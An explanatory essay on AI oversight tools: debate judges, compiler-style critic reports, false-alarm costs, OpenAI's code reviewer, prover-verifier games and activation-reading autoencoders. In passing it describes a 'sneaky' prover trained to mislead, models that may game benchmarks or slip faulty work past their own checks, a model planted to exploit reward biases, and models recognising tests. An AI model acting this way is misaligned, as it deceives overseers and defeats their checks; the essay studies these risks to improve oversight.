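In their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges that verify a criticism, by tracing the code or working through the argument themselves, from judges that treat it as testimony, summarizing what each side claims and deciding which to believe. The post gives an example of each.

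One programming task asked for a tree, a structure in which each node except the root hangs from another node. A node's subtree consists of the node itself and every node below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees had to add up to a given sum. The solution rejected a sum only if it was smaller than the number of nodes, n. This check was too weak, because the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. With three nodes, the smallest sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, from a root with two nodes directly below it.

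Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the task and accepted the solution. The critic then gave the correct minimum and a case where the solution failed. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried three nodes with a sum of 3, and rejected the solution. It only had to check a claim about a small case rather than solve the whole task.

In the other example, a program worked for every input from 1 upwards but failed for 0, and the critic correctly reported this. The judge wrote a table of checks that looked like verification, but one row described a special rule for 0 that the program did not contain. The judge then rejected the critic's objection with high confidence. Running the program with the input 0 would have exposed the fault.

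These examples suggest that it matters whether judges verify the critic's claims, but the scores can't show how much. In the pairs where the critic helped, judges scored within about three points of the critic itself, and a judge that copied the critic would have done about as well. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so even a judge that verified its claims might have gained little. Verification would matter more with a critic that was often wrong or tried to mislead, because a judge that copied it would repeat its errors.

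Elasky and colleagues advise developers to run two checks on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on a critic. Developers should measure whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, then read transcripts to see whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The researchers doubt that more rounds of debate will help if either check fails. They studied only five pairs of models and did not test open-ended work such as research plans.

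Later replies may be more useful when debate is part of a model's training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which also used a model as judge, found that letting the first debater answer the critic helped more when the judge was weaker. With that extra turn, accuracy with a weakened judge was nearly the same as with the normal judge and no extra turn.

A judge can reach the correct verdict without finding the real fault, for example by rejecting a faulty program because of a bug that isn't there. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that most oversight research scores only the verdict. McAleese and colleagues went further by having raters record whether each critique named the inserted bug. *FindTheFlaws* provides solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, many with errors that experts have identified. So far Recchia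 and colleagues have used it to test models, but researchers could also use it to test whether people who reject a solution understand what is wrong with it.

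## Should oversight tools report like a compiler?

An AI critic can find a real fault and still be no help, if the person reading its report can't tell that the fault is real. The form of the report therefore matters as well as the critic's accuracy. Suppose an AI agent writes code for a shop that takes 10% off orders of 100 euros or more, and a critic detects that an order of exactly 100 euros gets no discount. The critic could report it like this:

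```
discount.py:14: an order of exactly 100.00 gets no discount
  evidence:   task says "100 euros or more"; line 14 tests total > 100
  to confirm: run discounted(100.00); expected 90.00, got 100.00
```

A model that finds a bug in a function could write a short report, or it could write three paragraphs about the function's logic, the importance of boundary cases and the effect on customers. The short report is brief and the reader can check it, as with a compiler's diagnostic, but it is not repeatable, because the model might miss the same bug tomorrow.

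Brief findings are better when readers can easily check them. Some questions, such as whether a model's advice was honest, have no easy check. For these, a compiler-like format makes a judgement look more certain without making it more reliable.

### Less need for trust

The shop's programmer can run the function with 100.00 and see what it returns. That result comes from the program, so it doesn't depend on whether the critic is brilliant, careless or trained to mislead. This helps in oversight, where the critic is sometimes a copy of the model that did the work and may miss the same mistakes.

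A short finding, such as a line number and a test, also gives a critic less opportunity to persuade. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, longer explanations made people more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Readers confirm or reject each finding, so developers can also measure how often such findings are wrong and compare versions of the critic. A three-paragraph reply is harder to score, because it might contain five claims, two of them false, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether to count it as correct.

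These advantages apply only to the faults the critic reports. A critic could list ten real but trivial faults and leave out the serious one, and every item would pass the test. To measure what a critic misses, a team has to plant faults, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, or have people examine a sample of the work the critic did not flag.

### The price of a false alarm

The time people need to confirm a finding can matter as much as the critic's accuracy. In this example, a critic checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are faulty.

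| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The critic catches 80% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags only 10% of the sound ones. But sound outputs are so much more common that only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are right. Reviewing all the flags takes 2.25 hours if a failing test settles each one in a minute, but 33.75 hours if a person has to read for 15 minutes to settle each one.

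The slow review still takes less time than reading all 1,000 outputs, which would take 250 hours. However, a reviewer who finds that seven flags in ten are wrong may stop reading them carefully, as developers did with static analysis tools. The calculation also assumes that people resolve every flag correctly, which they won't if a test has the wrong expected output.

False alarms become a bigger problem as faults become rarer. If only five of the 1,000 outputs are faulty and the critic is as accurate as before, it catches four and raises about 100 false alarms, so only 4% of its flags are right. Finding one real fault then takes about 26 minutes with the quick test or six and a half hours with the slow reading. People who look for rare but dangerous behaviour, such as sabotage by an AI agent, face this problem.

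### When a reviewer should stay silent

OpenAI faced this problem when it built an automated reviewer that comments on proposed changes to software. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. They wanted it to show findings for which this value is high:

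P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

To illustrate the formula, suppose a finding has a 30% chance of being right, a correct finding saves an hour of later work, and a false alarm wastes five minutes on top of the time spent checking. If checking takes one minute, the value is 0.3 × 60 − 1 − 0.7 × 5, or 13.5 minutes saved on average. If checking takes 15 minutes, the value is −0.5 minutes, and the reviewer should not report it. Even a correct finding can have a negative value. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

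By the same formula, a tool with many false alarms can be worth using. If the fault would waste ten hours instead of one, a finding that takes 15 minutes to check saves 161.5 minutes on average. OpenAI's preference for few false alarms therefore suits everyday code, where developers can ignore the tool and many faults are quick to fix later. Someone watching for sabotage should accept many more false alarms.

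OpenAI uses more sensitive checks when it trains models to write code. Those checks can use extra information about the task, and catching mistakes matters more during training than avoiding false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues think a single checker for both jobs could fail at both. For example, a model trained to pass its checks might learn an overly cautious style that frustrates users.

A reviewer that withholds doubtful findings gives faulty code a clean review more often, and teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. A tool could reduce this risk by listing separately what it tested without finding a fault, what it suspected but could not confirm, and what it did not examine. Compilers and type checkers often omit this information too. For example, mypy can skip a function without reporting that it did so.

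### Results from OpenAI's reviewer

Giving automated code reviewers more evidence helped more than caution alone could have. Earlier reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and a little surrounding code. A GPT-5 model that could also read the whole codebase and run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, whereas making a reviewer more cautious normally improves one of these at the expense of the other.

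At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Under Google's measure of effective false positives, the other 47% might all count as false alarms, which would far exceed Google's 10% limit. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, though, because Google relies partly on developers to report unhelpful comments.

A code change also doesn't prove that the comment was right. Authors often made the change with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and some may have accepted a comment without checking it. More than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive, though people who react may not be typical.

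The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on changes by people. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so the researchers watch these figures for signs that the model is learning to get faulty work past its own checks. So far they consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but they say they have no clean way to measure this directly.

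Checking code may also need less computation than writing it. With a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. The test included only known bugs, so it can't measure how many others the reviewer missed. The reviewer's performance also fell faster on model-written code when the researchers reduced its computation. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz argues that people's ability to verify code must grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it.

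### Testing a finding before anyone reads it

A tool can also check a conversational hint by running code. The model writes each hint along with the repair it points to. The tool applies this repair to a copy of the program and runs the tests. If they pass, the student sees the hint but not the repair. If they fail, the tool requests another hint or shows nothing.

For the discount program, the hint might be "What happens to an order of exactly 100 euros?" and the hidden repair would replace `>` with `>=`. A test with an order of 100 euros would show that the repair works, but not that the hint is clear. The same repair could come with a hint as vague as "check your condition".

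Some products combine several of these ideas. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a set of checks for AI coding agents. While an agent is working, a critic model scores how likely the attempt is to succeed, and a low score can stop the attempt or make the agent try again. Another agent comments on the code, and a third runs the changed software to check that it works as intended.

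The critic's score would be hard for a person to check, but OpenHands uses it mainly to decide whether to continue. A wrongly low score wastes some computing time, while a wrongly high one lets a broken attempt through to the other checks. This description comes from the vendor, so it illustrates the design but doesn't show how well it works.

### Where a short report fails

Many important questions have no checker. If someone asks a chatbot whether to move their pension, an overseer may want to know whether the advice was honest. No test can settle this, because honest and misleading advice can consist of the same true sentences. The problem also affects judgements about whole AI systems. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores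 on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests.

An overseer can still check parts of the question. A critic might report that the pension advice omits an exit fee listed on page 12 of the plan's terms, or that the model gave the opposite advice when the seller asked the same question. A reader could confirm either in a few minutes. Neither finding would establish whether the model was honest, and a team that counts only checkable findings may neglect that question. But a confident essay about the model's honesty would not settle it either. Cotra argues that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgement, which is a reason to develop better measurements.

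A bare finding is also useless to someone who can't interpret it, as with the novices who couldn't use valid test cases. A manager who learns that `discounted(100.00)` returned 100.00 may not know whether that is a problem. The tool can offer an explanation on request, below the finding, where an expert can skip it. Separating the two also limits the harm from a bad explanation, because the test result remains valid even if the explanation is wrong. But an explanation can't replace knowledge of the task, so someone who doesn't know the shop's discount policy still has to ask whether 90.00 is correct.

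Formatting a report like compiler output can make a guess look like a fact. In "line 14: deceptive comment, severity 8.2", only the line number is a fact. "Deceptive" is a judgement, and nobody can test whether the severity should be 8.2 or 7.9. Designers can guard against this by requiring every finding to include a way to confirm it. If the critic can't supply one, the tool could omit the finding, or label it as an opinion and add the critic's record, such as "reviewers agreed with 12 of the last 20 comments of this kind". That record measures agreement, which can be high when reviewers are too trusting.

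### Training models to write checkable work

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They trained two models from the GPT-4 family, a larger "prover" to write solutions and a smaller "verifier" to judge them.

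In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds to predict which were correct. They then rewarded the prover for solutions that the verifier rated highly, which had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. The next verifier was trained on both kinds of solution, so it became harder to fool.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but people with limited time struggled to evaluate its solutions. The helpful prover's solutions remained easier to follow, and people judged them more accurately as training went on. The prover had not trained on these people's judgements, so what it learned from a small verifier carried over to human readers.

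People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, which contained increasingly subtle errors. The method therefore produces both a model that is easy to check and one that is good at misleading people. In real use, a reader can't see which role a model is playing and would need the trained verifier as well as clear writing. The training also requires problems with known answers, so it can't be applied directly to questions such as whether pension advice is honest.

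Models that produced checkable solutions got fewer answers right, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points, with 60% of answers correct instead of 80%. They tried to avoid it by dividing the work between two models. The solver learned only to find the right answer, and the translator learned to rewrite the solution in a checkable form while keeping the same answer.

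| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept 99.8% of the solver's answers, including wrong ones, which the verifier was supposed to reject. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, but the models were small and old, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee say the older method may have done badly partly because their version of it didn't let the prover reason before writing its solution.

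The translation doesn't have to follow the solver's actual reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check whether a solution is right, from explainability, which shows how the model reached it. Legibility may be enough for a mathematics problem, but an overseer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file, or whether it recognized a safety test, needs an explanation of the model's reasoning.

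### Translating a model's internal activity

Many monitoring systems read a model's outputs and its written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended, and warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

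At Anthropic, Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One of the newer methods produces text explanations of a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how the method trains two more copies of the model. The first learns to turn an activation into a written explanation, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 for reconstruction, where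 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

The text is easy to read, but the score does not show that it is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critique on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that the training objective doesn't require explanations to be readable or accurate. When Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a rhyme about a rabbit, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Readers can catch an error like that by checking the prompt, but they have no comparable text to check when an explanation describes the model's plans.

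The second copy provides a possible check, because deleting a claim that describes something in the activation should make the reconstruction worse. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, deleting true claims about the input worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

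A stronger check is to change the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For the rhyme, the explanations suggested that the model had planned to end on "rabbit" before it began the line. The researchers replaced references to the rabbit with references to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, but this check is the closest equivalent here to running a failing test.

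The researchers use the translations to find leads, then confirm them by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Long before the model wrote any Russian, the translations repeatedly mentioned a user whose first language was Russian. The researchers therefore searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. Other people could check these examples without trusting the translations that led to the search.

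The team also tested the method on a model with a planted fault. They had trained a version of Claude to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, which produced odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor had to find the common cause of these habits. When it had no access to the training data, the translations raised its success rate from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%, so it still failed in most attempts. When it could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, an ordinary search worked well and the translations added nothing.

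Numbers based on the translations can look more exact than they are. On a popular coding benchmark, Claude appeared to think it was being tested on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if the explanation for even one of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned being tested, so choosing 100 tokens could have given a higher figure. They therefore recommend using the percentages to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

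False alarms would also be a problem for this kind of monitoring. If 1% of ordinary conversations triggered a warning, 100,000 conversations would produce 1,000 warnings, and no one-minute test could establish whether each one was correct. The translations also take a lot of compute, because the system writes hundreds of tokens to explain each activation. When Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026, the company considered it impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training. Lindsey's update argues that the declining value of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.
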